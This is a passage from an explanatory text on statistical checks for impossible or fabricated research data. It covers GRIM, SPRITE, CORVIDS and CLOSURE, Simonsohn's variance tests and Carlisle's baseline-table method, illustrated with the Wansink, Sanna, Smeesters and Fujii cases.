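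Missing answers to individual questions cause a subtler problem. If someone skips one of three questions, the researchers may average the other two. That person's score changes in steps of 1/2 while everyone else's changes in steps of 1/3, so kN is no longer the right denominator. An author raised this objection with Brown and Heathers, who found that it explained the inconsistencies in only one of their cases.

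**The number of decimals.** In the study of 40 people, a missing final zero would change which group sizes are possible. If the mean reported as 5.3 was really 5.30, a split into 19 and 21 is ruled out, because no whole number divided by 19 rounds to 5.30. A split into 17 and 23 is still possible, since 122/23 is 5.304. Scrutiny requires users to enter each mean as text, which preserves any final zeros.

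When means are reported to two decimals, a mean can fall exactly halfway between two rounded values, as 3.125 does, only if the denominator is a multiple of 8. Because programs round such halves differently, Brown and Heathers accept either direction, which avoids false alarms but reduces the test's power. For 40 people, 60 of the 100 possible two-decimal endings pass, instead of the 40 that would pass under a single rounding rule. For 80 people, all 100 pass.

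The choice of rounding rule can change the result of the test. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* discusses a trial of relaxation for cancer patients, with 40 people in each group and a score that added up eight yes/no answers. Two of the reported means were 5.67 and 5.77. The closest totals, 227 and 231, give means of 5.675 and 5.775, which become 5.68 and 5.78 whether rounded up or to the nearest even digit. The preprint therefore counts both means as "borderline" failures, but both would pass under Brown and Heathers' rule. The journal later retracted the trial article after concerns about its data and p-values, but these two means are not strong evidence against it.

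Rounding twice can also create an impossible mean. In one dataset that Brown and Heathers received, the statistical program SPSS had displayed 8.4448 as 8.445. The author then rounded this by hand to 8.45 instead of the correct 8.44. Allowing halves to be rounded either up or down does not prevent this kind of false alarm.

### A dispute over the denominator

Wisman and Shrira (2020), in *Sexual Chemosignals*, collected sweat from women who had watched either an erotic film or a documentary about building bridges. In the first experiment, 24 men rated the pleasantness and sexiness of each sample from 1 to 7, and the average of the two ratings was its attractiveness score. In the second, 32 men also rated each sample's attractiveness, and the score was the average of all three ratings. The men found the scent of sexually aroused women more attractive in both experiments.

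Sakaluk (2020), in *Getting Serious About the Assessment and Promotion of Replicable Sexual Science*, doubted that there was any credible effect. According to the preprint on GRIM's assumptions, he used N as the denominator for the means, while Wisman and Shrira argued for 2N or 3N. Working through the four attractiveness means from these experiments with both denominators gives the following:

| Experiment and film | Mean | Sakaluk's denominator | Wisman and Shrira's denominator |
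|---|---|---|---|
| 1, erotic film | 3.60 | 24: impossible | 48: possible (173/48) |
| 1, documentary | 3.33 | 24: possible (80/24) | 48: possible (160/48) |
| 2, erotic film | 2.44 | 32: possible (78/32) | 96: possible (234/96) |
| 2, documentary | 2.18 | 32: impossible | 96: possible (209/96) |

The actual denominators are even larger. Each man in the first experiment rated samples from 11 women in each condition, so the mean of 3.60 summarises 24 × 11 × 2 = 528 ratings. The second experiment had six women, and each mean summarises 32 × 6 × 3 = 576 ratings. Wisman and Shrira were right that their means were possible, but with denominators this large, any mean reported to two decimals is possible, so GRIM could not have ruled any out.

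Other numbers in the article are testable. The women rated their own arousal and mood after each film, and the men in the second experiment rated their own arousal after smelling each set of samples. Each rating was a single whole number, and the groups had 6, 11 or 32 people. The article reports 12 means of these ratings for the first two experiments. All 12 pass GRIM, and their SDs all pass GRIMMER. Numbers made up without a dataset would be very unlikely to all pass.

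This does not settle whether the scent had an effect. In a further commentary, *Broad Agreement, But Notes of Caution With the Implications of Sakaluk's (2020)*, McCarthy, Erickson and colleagues (2021) still found Sakaluk's case persuasive overall and the remaining anomalies troubling. They also identified an error that GRIM cannot detect. Wisman and Shrira had apparently calculated the effect size in SDs with a formula meant for two separate groups, although the same men rated both kinds of sample. This doubled the reported effects, so the first experiment's effect was given as 1.18 SDs instead of 0.59. McCarthy and colleagues hoped that Wisman and Shrira would use their data to confirm or rebut the remaining criticisms.

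## Reconstructing possible samples with SPRITE and CLOSURE

Suppose 20 people rate a canteen lunch from 1 to 5, and a paper reports a mean of 3.00 and an SD of 2.05. Both numbers look ordinary and pass GRIM and GRIMMER, but the only set of answers that produces them is ten 1s and ten 5s. Such a split is possible, but readers would expect the paper to mention it.

Neither test uses the ends of the scale, so some other impossible combinations of mean and SD pass both, such as a reported mean of 4.50 and SD of 1.50 for the same lunch.

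### The largest possible SD

When all scores lie between a minimum and a maximum, the mean M limits how far they can spread:

SD² ≤ (max − M) × (M − min) × N/(N − 1)

The bound holds because the product (max − x) × (x − min) is never negative for any score x between the two limits. The average of this product over all the scores equals (max − M) × (M − min) minus the variance calculated with N in the denominator, so that variance cannot be larger than (max − M) × (M − min). Multiplying by N/(N − 1) gives the corresponding bound for the usual variance, which has N − 1 in the denominator.

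For the lunch with a mean of 4.50, the variance can be at most 0.5 × 3.5 × 20/19 = 1.84. The SD can therefore be at most 1.36, so the reported 1.50 is impossible.

The SD only reaches this limit if everyone answers with the minimum or the maximum, and often no such combination gives the right total. Twenty answers with a mean of 4.50 add up to 90, which is impossible with only 1s and 5s. The most spread-out sample with that total has seventeen 5s, one 3 and two 1s, with an SD of 1.28. Similarly, the formula gives 2.80 for the fixed-bedtime group in the sleep study, slightly above the true maximum of 2.75. The formula therefore misses a few impossible SDs, but it never rejects a possible one if the checker has the right scale and allows for rounding.

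### Building a sample step by step

SPRITE (sample parameter reconstruction via iterative techniques) looks for actual answers that fit the reported numbers. Heathers, Anaya and colleagues, in *Recovering data from summary statistics*, introduced it in 2018. The program needs the mean, the SD, N and the ends of the scale, and it works like this:

1. Fill the sample with any values on the scale that add up to the right total.
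2. Choose two values. If the SD is too small, lower the smaller one by 1 and raise the larger one by 1. If the SD is too large, move them towards each other. The total stays the same either way.
3. Repeat until the SD rounds to the reported one or the program reaches a set number of attempts.
4. Start again from a different sample to look for other solutions.

Take the ten people from the GRIMMER example, with a mean of 3.50 and an SD of 1.27, and suppose the scale runs from 1 to 7. Their answers have to add up to 35. Five 3s and five 4s do, but they are too close together. Changing a 3 to a 2 and a 4 to a 5 spreads them out, and three such changes are enough:

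| Changes made | Answers | SD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 1.27 |

Because SPRITE picks its pairs at random, it could instead have turned a 2 into a 1 and a 5 into a 6 after the second change. The SD would then be 1.43, which is too large, so the next step would have to bring two values closer together. Changing the remaining 2 to a 3 and the remaining 5 to a 4 would give 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 6, which also has an SD of 1.27.

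A checker can add anything else the paper reports about the answers, for instance that exactly three people chose 4. The program then keeps those values fixed and changes only the others. CRAN's *rsprite2*, a version for R, also handles scores that average several questions. (CRAN is the main repository of R packages.)

### Listing every possible sample

SPRITE finds some of the samples that fit the reported statistics, but not necessarily all. CORVIDS, a program by Sean Wilner, Katherine Wood and Daniel Simons, finds every one by solving equations for the number of people who gave each answer. Wood (2018) explains in *CORVIDS* that there are three equations, one each for the sample size, the mean and the variance, and that only whole numbers count as solutions.

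In the example above, the seven unknown counts have to add up to 10, the answers to 35, and the squared answers to 137. Exactly seven samples satisfy all three conditions:

| Sample | 1s | 2s | 3s | 4s | 5s | 6s | 7s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
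| F | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

CORVIDS first finds one solution and then works out which exchanges leave all three sums unchanged. For example, one 1 and three 3s have the same sum and the same sum of squares as three 2s and one 4. This exchange turns sample B into D, and F into A.

When a scale has three possible answers, three equations are enough to determine how many times each answer was given. Wood tried CORVIDS on a study that rated pedestrians' behaviour from 1 to 3 and whose author had shared the raw data. The program found a single solution for each of the six conditions in about two minutes, and she reports that the solutions were correct. Summary statistics from a small study can therefore reveal more about the participants' answers than the researchers intended.

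CORVIDS becomes very slow as samples grow. CLOSURE, a newer program, also finds every solution but is much faster. Nathanael Larigaldie first wrote it in Python. The R package *unsum* (Jung, 2026), which reached release 0.3.0 in September 2026, provides a version for R. The example on the package's CRAN page has 130 people, a mean of 2.7 and an SD of 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5. There are about 12.8 million ways to divide 130 people among five answers, and 5,359 of them fit that mean and SD.

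The 5,359 possible samples are much alike, so nobody needs to read through them all. On average, they contain 67 ones, 48 fives and only 15 answers in between. The argument behind the limit on the SD also shows that at least 107 of the 130 people chose 1 or 5 in every sample. If the reported numbers are right, this is also true of the original data.

The documentation of such programs needs checking too. A help page from June 2025, *closure_generate*, lists three possible samples for 70 people with a mean of 2.9 and an SD of 0.5 on the same scale. But at least four fit: 11 twos, 55 threes and 4 fours; 12, 53 and 5; 13, 51 and 6; and 14, 49 and 7. Many more fit if the exact mean can differ slightly from 2.9. The page predates version 0.3.0, so the current program may well count correctly.

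Complete enumeration is still impractical when the range is wide. If 45 children can each take between 0 and 60 carrots, there are about 10³⁰ possible samples. SPRITE can handle such cases because it only has to find a few solutions.

### Interpreting the samples

If SPRITE finds a sample, the reported numbers are possible, and anyone can confirm this with a calculator. A failed search proves much less, because the program may have got stuck or run out of attempts before reaching a solution. Heathers and colleagues found this to be rare: in 294 test runs on a scale from 1 to 7, with up to 99 people, SPRITE always succeeded. They still advise running it several times and then confirming a failure with a complete method such as CORVIDS. A reported SD that breaks the limit also proves that the numbers are impossible.

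The seven samples in the table aren't necessarily equally likely, so the fact that one of them contains a 7 doesn't mean there is a one in seven chance that somebody answered 7. Different people could have given each answer, so sample A could have come about in 25,200 ways, but sample G in only 90. If all ten people had picked their answers at random, samples with a 7 would account for less than one in a thousand of the ways to get any of the seven. Real people don't answer at random, so the true chance depends on how they tend to answer the question, which SPRITE has no information about. SPRITE also reaches some samples more often than others because of how it searches.

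Heathers and colleagues give a similar warning, but they argue that a participant's actual answer is "a matter of fact, not of probability". This isn't quite convincing, since people sensibly give probabilities for facts they don't know. The warning holds because calculating a probability requires a model of how people answer, which a list of samples doesn't provide.

The same goes for judging whether a sample is absurd. A split between 1s and 5s would be strange in ratings of a canteen lunch but not in answers to a question about abortion. A heavily skewed distribution is normal when, for example, most people reject a statement, though many people expect a bell shape. A checker therefore has to know what was measured and how before deciding that a reconstruction is suspicious.

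### The pizza papers

SPRITE grew out of an investigation into Brian Wansink, who ran the Food and Brand Lab at Cornell University. He was well known for research on how packaging, portion sizes and surroundings affect what people eat, and he contributed to the 2010 US dietary guidelines, according to the public radio station WRVO (2018).

The four buffet articles that van der Zee and colleagues examined appeared to come from one field experiment, in which diners paid either $4 or $8 for an all-you-can-eat lunch. A blog post by Wansink had drawn attention to the articles. When the statistician Andrew Gelman shared the critique on his blog, he noted that Wansink himself had called the experiment "flawed".

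Some of the errors can be seen without a calculator. One table reports means of 2.25 and 3.92 for a group of ten people, but the group's mean rating can only change in steps of 0.1. The group sizes in that table add up to 89, while the article gives the sample size as 95. The degrees of freedom in the text imply a sample of 87 in one place and 86 in another.

Comparing the articles revealed further contradictions. One of them appeared to use the same diners as another but to leave out those who had eaten more than three slices. Its groups should therefore have been no larger, yet three of these four were:

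| Diners who ate | Price | All diners | Without those who ate more than three slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 slice | $4 | 15 | 18 |
| Exactly 1 slice | $8 | 22 | 19 |
| Exactly 2 slices | $4 | 6 | 18 |
| Exactly 2 slices | $8 | 12 | 21 |

Statcheck found no errors in any of the four articles, but it could not read most of their test results.

Van der Zee and colleagues asked for the data, but the lab's communications specialist suggested that they repeat the study instead. The lab published the data a few months later, along with its own reanalysis. In *Statistical infarction*, Anaya (2017) examined the release with van der Zee and Brown. They found no evidence that anyone had made the data up, but a worrying number of answers were missing, unusual or logically impossible. They also found the lab's explanations confusing and incomplete, and recommended retracting all four articles.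 By then they had identified problems in at least 45 of the lab's publications.

### Carrots, steak and soup

Heathers and colleagues used SPRITE on three of the lab's other articles. One claimed that schoolchildren eat more carrots when the menu calls them "X-ray Vision Carrots". In the control group, where the carrots had no special name, 45 children took a mean of 19.4 carrots with an SD of 19.9. GRIM and GRIMMER were no use here because the article gave the mean and SD to only one decimal place.

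Because a child can't take fewer than zero carrots, an SD as large as the mean implies that some children took a great many. If every child had taken 39 or fewer, the SD could not have reached 19.9, even allowing for rounding, so at least one child must have taken 40 or more. If no child took more than 40, about half must have taken nearly 40 and the other half almost none. A higher maximum allows a more natural distribution, but then a few children must have taken more than 40.

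The largest number of carrots any child took could have been 40, if twenty children took 40 each, three took 36, 33 and 4, and the other 22 took none. Heathers and colleagues put the smallest possible maximum at 41 because SPRITE found no solution below that. The difference hardly matters for the carrot data, but it shows that a failed search doesn't prove that no solution exists.

The table also contained a simpler error. The carrots eaten and the carrots left over should add up to the carrots taken, but in the control group 6.8 and 13.2 make 20.0, not the reported 19.4. The other two groups had the same problem.

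In February 2018, the lab published a long correction. The "carrots" had been matchstick carrots, each a quarter of a carrot cut lengthwise, so 40 of them would be a realistic portion. The children had been 3 to 5 years old, not 8 to 11, as BuzzFeed had already reported. The correction also changed every mean in the table. The reconstruction had therefore pointed to a real fault in the article, though not to invented data. The original dataset never became public, so nobody can check how many pieces the children in the first version took. The journal later retracted the article, citing a problem with its "funding attribution".

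The second article asked men and women to rate comfort foods from 1 to 5. Men gave steak or beef a mean of 3.2, and according to the text, 77% of them rated it 4 or 5. The lowest mean consistent with that percentage occurs if all of these men chose 4 and all the others chose 1, which gives 0.77 × 4 + 0.23 × 1 = 3.31. If the 77% was rounded up, the mean could be as low as about 3.30, but a mean reported as 3.2 can be at most 3.25. At least one of the two numbers is wrong, and neither GRIM nor GRIMMER could have detected the error.

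The third was Wansink's best-known experiment, in which some people unknowingly ate from soup bowls that refilled through a hidden tube. The 31 people with these bowls estimated that they had eaten 9.8 ounces on average, with an SD of 9.2. The article reported that only two of them guessed 16 ounces or more. If those two gave the same whole-number answer, it must have been at least 31 ounces. An answer of exactly 31 ounces would require nearly everyone else to have guessed either 0 or 15. Higher answers would make the other guesses look more natural, but the article doesn't mention such extreme values.

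In the group with ordinary bowls, nine of the 23 people guessed 16 ounces or more. The group's mean of 8.2 ounces leaves at most about 45 ounces for the other 14, or roughly three each. Heathers and colleagues found that most of those nine guesses would have to be 16 or close to it, which they considered unrealistic. This example is less persuasive than the steak one, because 16 fluid ounces is an American pint and people like to guess round amounts.

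### Cornell's findings

Cornell's first inquiry, in 2017, found "inappropriate data handling and statistical analysis" but no scientific misconduct, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell Prof Brian Wansink Resigns After Academic Misconduct Investigation* (2018). But after a longer investigation, the university announced in September 2018 that Wansink had committed academic misconduct, including misreporting data and failing to preserve research results. It removed him from teaching and research, and he resigned, effective at the end of the academic year.

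The missing records damaged Wansink as much as the wrong numbers did. That same week, the medical journal JAMA retracted six of his studies. Cornell had told the editors it could not vouch for them because he had not kept the original data, according to the public radio station KPBS (2018). Wansink told the student newspaper that his team had thrown away the paper questionnaires after copying the answers into spreadsheets. By October, he had 13 retractions, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Professors Urge Cornell to Release Wansink Investigation* (2018).

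Wansink admitted to statistical mistakes but denied fraud. He told the Associated Press (2018) that he had never intentionally misreported data and believed others would confirm his findings.

Brown and 50 colleagues then asked Cornell to publish its full report, he recalls in *A coda to the Wansink story* (2023). The university refused, citing the anonymity of the people it had interviewed. In its reply, however, it listed data falsification among the findings and announced a second investigation into whether the misconduct had affected federally funded research, according to WXXI News' *Cornell finds laboratory head falsified data* (2018). Without the full report, outsiders cannot see what evidence supported the finding of falsification, or whether that evidence included any of the impossible numbers.

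## Checking whether groups are too alike in variances and baseline tables

An invented study can pass every test described so far if each mean and SD is one that real data could produce. It is harder to invent groups that differ by a believable amount. Simonsohn's test compares the SDs or means of the groups in an experiment. Carlisle's test compares the groups of patients in a medical trial before treatment begins.

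### How much SDs vary by chance

Suppose several groups come from populations with exactly the same SD. Their sample SDs will still differ, with a standard error of about

SD / √(2(n − 1))

where n is the size of each group and the data are roughly bell-shaped. With an SD of 25 and 15 people per group, this is 25/√28, or 4.7. About a third of such groups would have an SD below 20 or above 30. In the hot sauce experiment by Sanna and colleagues, the three SDs were 24.58, 25.09 and 25.65.

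Simonsohn measured how close the three SDs were by taking their SD, which is 0.54. Chance alone should produce a value around 4.7. For three groups of equal size, the probability of a spread this small is roughly 1 − exp(−r²), where r is the observed spread divided by the expected one. Here r is 0.115, which gives a probability of 1.3%, the same as in his simulation.

The simulation is more flexible than the formula because it can reproduce the details of a study. Simonsohn drew the samples from normal distributions with the reported means, then rounded and truncated the values where necessary. For example, a count of fish has to be a whole number and cannot be negative.

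To combine experiments that used different units, Simonsohn divided each spread by the standard error of an SD. Sanna's three experiments gave these results:

| Measure | People per group | Spread as a share of the standard error | Simulated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on a task | 20 | 24% | 5.3% |
| Grams of hot sauce | 15 | 12% | 1.3% |
| Fish in a computer game | 15 | 17% | 2.6% |

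None of these probabilities is remarkable, and the first is not even significant. The pooled result is much stronger because all three experiments' results are in the same direction.

### The innocent explanations in Sanna's case

Some kinds of data naturally produce similar SDs. If 20 people answer a yes/no question coded as 0 and 1, the SD is 0.50 when eight say yes and 0.51 when ten do, so any two groups near an even split will have similar SDs. A test that assumes normally distributed data would treat this similarity as very unlikely. Simonsohn thought this problem was unlikely to affect measures as different as minutes, grams and numbers of fish. He also found that SDs varied far more in other researchers' studies that used similar measures.

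He also worried that he had run the test only because the SDs looked odd, since anyone who reads enough papers will find a strange coincidence in one of them. He therefore tested two other papers by Sanna's team. One contained a single experiment with three groups, and its SDs were also close together (p = .056). The other had three experiments with six to nine groups each, and the probability there was below 1 in 58 billion.

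For comparison, he took papers from a recent issue of the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* and divided the groups into sets of two or three. In all 17 sets from Sanna's papers, the spread was at most 25% of the standard error. This was true of four of the 39 other sets, or 10%. About 20% of two-group sets and 6% of three-group sets would have a spread this small by chance, so the other papers look normal.

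With the raw data from Sanna's paper, Simonsohn could draw his simulated samples from the participants' actual scores instead of a normal curve. The SDs were still as similar as the published ones in only 11 of 100,000 simulations. The groups' ranges were also similar. In one experiment, the gap between the highest and lowest score was 76, 76 and 74 in the three groups. A range depends on only two participants' scores, so it usually varies a lot unless many participants score at the ends of the scale.

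Sanna had already left the University of Michigan when the suspicions became public in 2012, according to Akst, in *Another victim of suspicious data*.

### Means that were too similar

Dirk Smeesters, a social psychologist at Erasmus University Rotterdam, had published an experiment with 169 people and 12 groups. Participants received a red, blue or white folder, wrote about Kate Moss, Albert Einstein, a model or a professor, and then answered 20 general knowledge questions. Smeesters predicted high scores in six of the groups and low scores in the other six. These were the mean numbers of correct answers:

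| Prediction | Group means |
|---|---|
| Low | 9.07, 9.43, 9.43, 9.56, 9.64, 9.78 |
| High | 11.43, 11.71, 11.77, 11.85, 12.00, 12.07 |

Here the SDs were unremarkable, but the means within each row were too close together. Most groups had 14 people and an SD of just under 3, so each mean had a standard error of about 0.75. The spread of the means within each row was less than a third of that. Simonsohn assumed in Smeesters' favour that all six groups in a row had the same true mean, so that writing about Kate Moss or Einstein made no difference. Even so, only 21 of 100,000 simulations produced means this similar.

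GRIM would have given a misleading impression of this table, because two of its means, 9.78 and 11.85, are impossible for 14 people but probably result from a trivial error. Simonsohn lists the scores of one group, which add up to 137. Their mean is 9.786, which somebody apparently cut to 9.78 instead of rounding to 9.79.

The same list of scores has another anomaly, which is that scores rarely repeat. The most common score, 10, occurs only three times among the 14 people. The most common score also occurs three times in eight of the other 11 groups, and only twice in the remaining three. Real scores cluster more than this, and again only 21 of 100,000 simulations had as little repetition. People who make up random numbers often avoid repetition. For example, they rarely include four heads in a row when inventing coin tosses. The two anomalies were almost unrelated in the simulations, and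 none of the 100,000 samples had both.

Simonsohn also obtained the raw data of a study in which people stated the most they would pay for each of two nearly identical T-shirts. The data had two odd features that were not visible in the published means and SDs. People like round prices, but only about one in five answers was a multiple of five, as if someone had picked the numbers at random. The two prices should also rise and fall together, since a person who likes one shirt will probably like the other, but their correlation was −.67. When Simonsohn ran the study himself with pictures of the same shirts, the correlation was +.80.

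Smeesters told the university's investigators that he might have scored two questions wrongly, and that people who knew one difficult answer might also have known another. Simonsohn replied that both would make the scores more variable, and that simulations drawn from the raw data already include such effects. Smeesters also said that he had excluded inattentive participants. Simonsohn answered that this lowers the SDs, which makes the same gaps between means look larger. That argument works for ordinary exclusions, but not if a researcher removes people until the means agree, which would itself be manipulation.

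The investigators found the results in two of Smeesters' papers highly unlikely, and he could not produce the raw data behind them, according to a Retraction Watch report quoted by Discover magazine.

Too little variation can also arise without fabrication. *Fake Data* (Simonsohn, 2014) compares the psychologists' results with those of Gregor Mendel's pea experiments, which are just as short of noise, though there is reasonable doubt about whether he faked them. One relevant difference is that Mendel's theory predicted exact ratios. If he recounted only the disappointing batches, or stopped counting when the ratio looked right, his results would move closer to the predicted ratios without him inventing any data. Sanna's theory did not predict equal SDs, so selective counting is a poor explanation for them. It is somewhat more plausible for Smeesters' means, because his hypothesis did sort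 the groups into two levels, but it would not explain the strange T-shirt prices.

### Carlisle's method for randomised trials

Simonsohn had to assume that the groups' true SDs or means were equal. Randomised trials guarantee something similar by design, because any difference between the groups before treatment must be due to chance. A p-value for such a difference is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 (a uniform distribution), so about 10% of the p-values should lie below .10 and another 10% above .90.

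Take an invented trial of a blood pressure drug with 50 patients in each group:

| Before treatment | Drug: mean (SD) | Placebo: mean (SD) | t | p | 1 − p | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (years) | 54.1 (10.0) | 54.3 (10.2) | 0.10 | .92 | .08 | −1.41 |
| Weight (kg) | 78.4 (12.1) | 78.1 (11.8) | 0.13 | .90 | .10 | −1.28 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 131.2 (15.3) | 131.8 (14.9) | 0.20 | .84 | .16 | −1.01 |
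| Haemoglobin (g/l) | 138.0 (12.6) | 137.7 (12.9) | 0.12 | .91 | .09 | −1.32 |

The t column doesn't show the direction of the difference. To combine the rows, the checker subtracts each p from 1 and converts the result to z, the value with that share of the area under the standard normal curve to its left. Using Stouffer's method, the checker then adds the z values and divides the sum by the square root of their number: −5.02/√4 = −2.51. Converting this back to a probability gives .006.

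A combined value near 0 means the groups are too similar, and a value near 1 means they are too different. If the four variables were independent, only six in a thousand properly randomised trials would score .006 or lower. No single row in the table looks suspicious, and many reviewers would take the close match as a sign of good randomisation.

*Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample* (Klang and Olsson, 2026) describes the full procedure. The checker calculates each p-value by t-test (for two groups), analysis of variance and simulation, then keeps the result closest to .5 after subtraction, which gives the trial the benefit of the doubt.

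### Fujii's trials

Carlisle first analysed trials by Yoshitaka Fujii, a Japanese anaesthetist who specialised in nausea after operations. Retraction Watch's *Update on Fujii* (2012) reproduced the abstract of the analysis, which covered 169 trials from 1991 to 2011. For 28 of 33 variables, the published values did not vary as expected by chance. The probability of each result arising by chance ranged from 1 in 25, which is weak evidence, to less than 1 in 10³³.

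Toho University had dismissed Fujii in February 2012, before the analysis appeared. That summer the Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists concluded that he had faked 172 papers, as Dyer (2012) reported in *Japanese doctor is heading for record number of retracted research papers*. The society's committee also interviewed co-authors and tried to obtain laboratory notebooks and patient records, so its verdict did not depend on the statistics alone.

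Simulations showed that Carlisle's original formula exaggerated how unlikely the data were, and in 2015 he and his colleagues reanalysed 158 of the trials. The number with a probability below 1 in 100,000 fell from 24 to 12. But 102 trials still had a probability below .05, when chance would produce about eight, so the conclusion about Fujii held.

### 5,087 trials and PREDIMED

The 2017 survey, *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling*, used six anaesthetic journals and two general ones, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Carlisle tested 29,789 variables. Besides the strict threshold of 1 in 10,000, he counted trials whose combined value was within .05 of either 0 or 1, which should include 10% of sound trials:

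| | Within .05 of 0 or 1 | Beyond 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Retracted trials (72) | 31 (43%) | 8 (11%) |
| Other trials (5,015) | 763 (15.2%) | 82 (1.6%) |

The looser threshold flagged fewer than half of the retracted trials, and the stricter one flagged just over one in ten. These rates are only rough guides to the test's sensitivity to fabrication, because journals also retract trials for other reasons, such as missing ethical approval. The comparison is also partly circular, because seven of the eight retracted trials beyond the strict threshold were by Fujii, whom Carlisle's earlier analysis had helped to expose.

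Among the trials that had not been retracted, 43 had probabilities below 1 in 10¹⁵. Carlisle concluded that their baseline data could not be correct. A misprint or a mislabelled column is an obvious possible explanation for probabilities this small.

The best-known trial to come under scrutiny was PREDIMED, a Spanish study of the Mediterranean diet and heart disease. Carlisle's questions about its randomisation contributed to its retraction, according to CrossFit's *How a data detective exposed suspicious medical trials*, a summary of a Nature article. Some participants had been assigned to a diet by household or clinic instead of individually. People who live together tend to eat alike and share other characteristics, so assigning them as a block makes the groups differ more than individual randomisation would, and the method can detect this. The data were not invented, and the researchers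 published a corrected analysis in 2018.

### Correlated variables

Most objections to Carlisle's method concern how it combines the p-values for individual variables into a single value for the trial. Stouffer's formula treats the variables as independent, but some, such as height and weight, are correlated.

Suppose each pair of the four variables in the invented trial had a correlation of .6. The z values would then have a correlation of about .3, because they don't reflect the direction of the differences. Allowing for this correlation raises the combined value about fivefold, from .006 to about .03. The groups still look rather similar, but the result is less unusual.

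Proschan and Shaw (2020), in *Diagnosing fraudulent baseline data in clinical trials*, conclude that it is extremely difficult to prove that a baseline table is inconsistent with chance without any information about the correlations between its variables. Papers seldom report these correlations. Simulations by Bolland and colleagues, which Klang and Olsson cite, found that correlation did not affect the distribution of baseline p-values. The two findings are compatible because each p-value is still uniform on its own, so a large pool of p-values from many trials looks as expected. But the p-values within one trial are correlated, which makes extreme combined values more common.

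Klang and Olsson tested how much this matters in practice. They applied Carlisle's method to 568 randomised trials from all fields of medicine that PubMed, a database of medical articles, had indexed in February 2022. Then they repeated the analysis, assuming various correlations between all the variables in a trial:

| Assumed correlation | Too similar (5% expected) | Too different (5% expected) |
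|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 18.3% |
| .2 | 6.0% | 16.9% |
| .4 | 3.3% | 13.7% |
| .6 | 2.1% | 10.4% |
| .8 | 1.1% | 8.1% |

A correlation somewhere between .2 and .4 among the variables in a baseline table would remove the excess of trials with overly similar groups. The excess of trials with overly different groups would remain even at .8, which is unrealistically high for a whole table.

Another of their results suggests that correlation plays a part. Among trials with more than seven variables, 34.6% had extreme combined values, compared with 18.9% of the others. Klang and Olsson take this as a reply to critics who worry that one wrong number can dominate a short table. But correlation would produce the same pattern, because its effect grows with the number of rows. If the z values had a correlation of .1, a sound trial would have about a 19% chance of an extreme result with seven variables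 and about 33% with 20. Real faults are also easier to detect in a longer table, so the comparison cannot show whether the pattern comes from correlation or from real faults.

### Rounding, skewed data and mislabelled columns

**Rounding.** If the invented trial had reported its means as whole numbers, the groups' mean ages, weights and haemoglobin levels would have looked identical. Each of those rows would have a p-value of exactly 1, and z would be infinite. Simulation reduces this problem because the program can round the simulated means in the same way and count how often they tie. Klang and Olsson found no significant difference between trials that reported at most one decimal and those that reported more, but the result was close to significance (p = .07).

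**Skewed data.** Hospital stays are a typical example, since most patients go home within days and a few stay for months. Klang and Olsson cite simulations in which skew made little difference, but Barnett (2023) found the opposite in *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables*. He used a standard test, different from Stouffer's method, to check whether the p-values within each simulated trial were uniform. The test wrongly rejected 43.8% of sound trials with skewed data. Rounding may be partly responsible, because his skewed trials had 1,000 participants, and the means of groups that large are so close that even rounding to one decimal can create many ties.

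**Standard errors printed as SDs.** Printing standard errors as SDs inflates t, as in the sleep study, so the groups look too different. If a paper labels SDs as standard errors, a checker who converts them will find the groups too similar. Klang and Olsson looked for trials whose extreme values one of these mistakes could explain. They found 23 among the 104 trials with overly different groups and nine among the 45 with overly similar ones. After excluding all 32, extreme values still appear in 20.6% of trials, twice the expected share. Klang and Olsson did not examine the trials individually, so they could not confirm that any of the 32 had confused SDs with standard errors.

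Stratified randomisation balances the groups on purpose, which should make them more alike, but Klang and Olsson found no significant difference between stratified and other trials. Trials with overly similar groups were, if anything, more common without stratification. This is reassuring for this kind of check in general, but a checker still has to read how the researchers assigned patients in each trial, because some schemes balance many characteristics at once.

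Of the 568 trials, 26.2% had values within .05 of 0 or 1, compared with 15.6% in Carlisle's survey. The biggest gap was at the top, where 9.3% of the trials scored .999 or higher, compared with 2.0% in his. The two surveys covered different journals and years, but they also calculated the values differently. When the software produced a value of exactly 0 or 1, Carlisle's code left it out, while Klang and Olsson moved it slightly inwards and kept it. A value of 1 adjusted this way becomes a z of about 8.2. In a table with seven variables, the median in their sample, one such row is enough to push the trial to .999. Klang and Olsson write in their abstract that the excess indicates "problems with randomisation", which is stronger than their data allow, since misprints and correlated variables could account for a good part of it.

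### Newer versions of the test

Barnett developed an alternative that can also use percentages, such as the share of women in each group. It calculates a t statistic for every row of the table and measures how widely these values are spread. In a properly randomised trial, they should vary about as much as the t distribution predicts. The groups are too similar if the values are all close to zero, and too different if many are far from it. The model starts from a 50% probability that the spread is abnormal, and Barnett flags a table when the data raise that probability above 95%.

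He compared this with the test for uniform p-values on simulated tables, 500 of each kind:

| Simulated tables | Flagged by the p-value test | Flagged by Barnett's model |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, strongly correlated variables | 6.4% | 11.0% |
| Sound, heavily rounded | 21.2% | 3.0% |
| Sound, small trials with yes/no data | 31.6% | 1.6% |
| Sound, large trials with skewed data | 43.8% | 1.2% |
| Faulty, groups too similar | 95.0% | 16.0% |
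| Faulty, groups too different | 74.6% | 86.4% |

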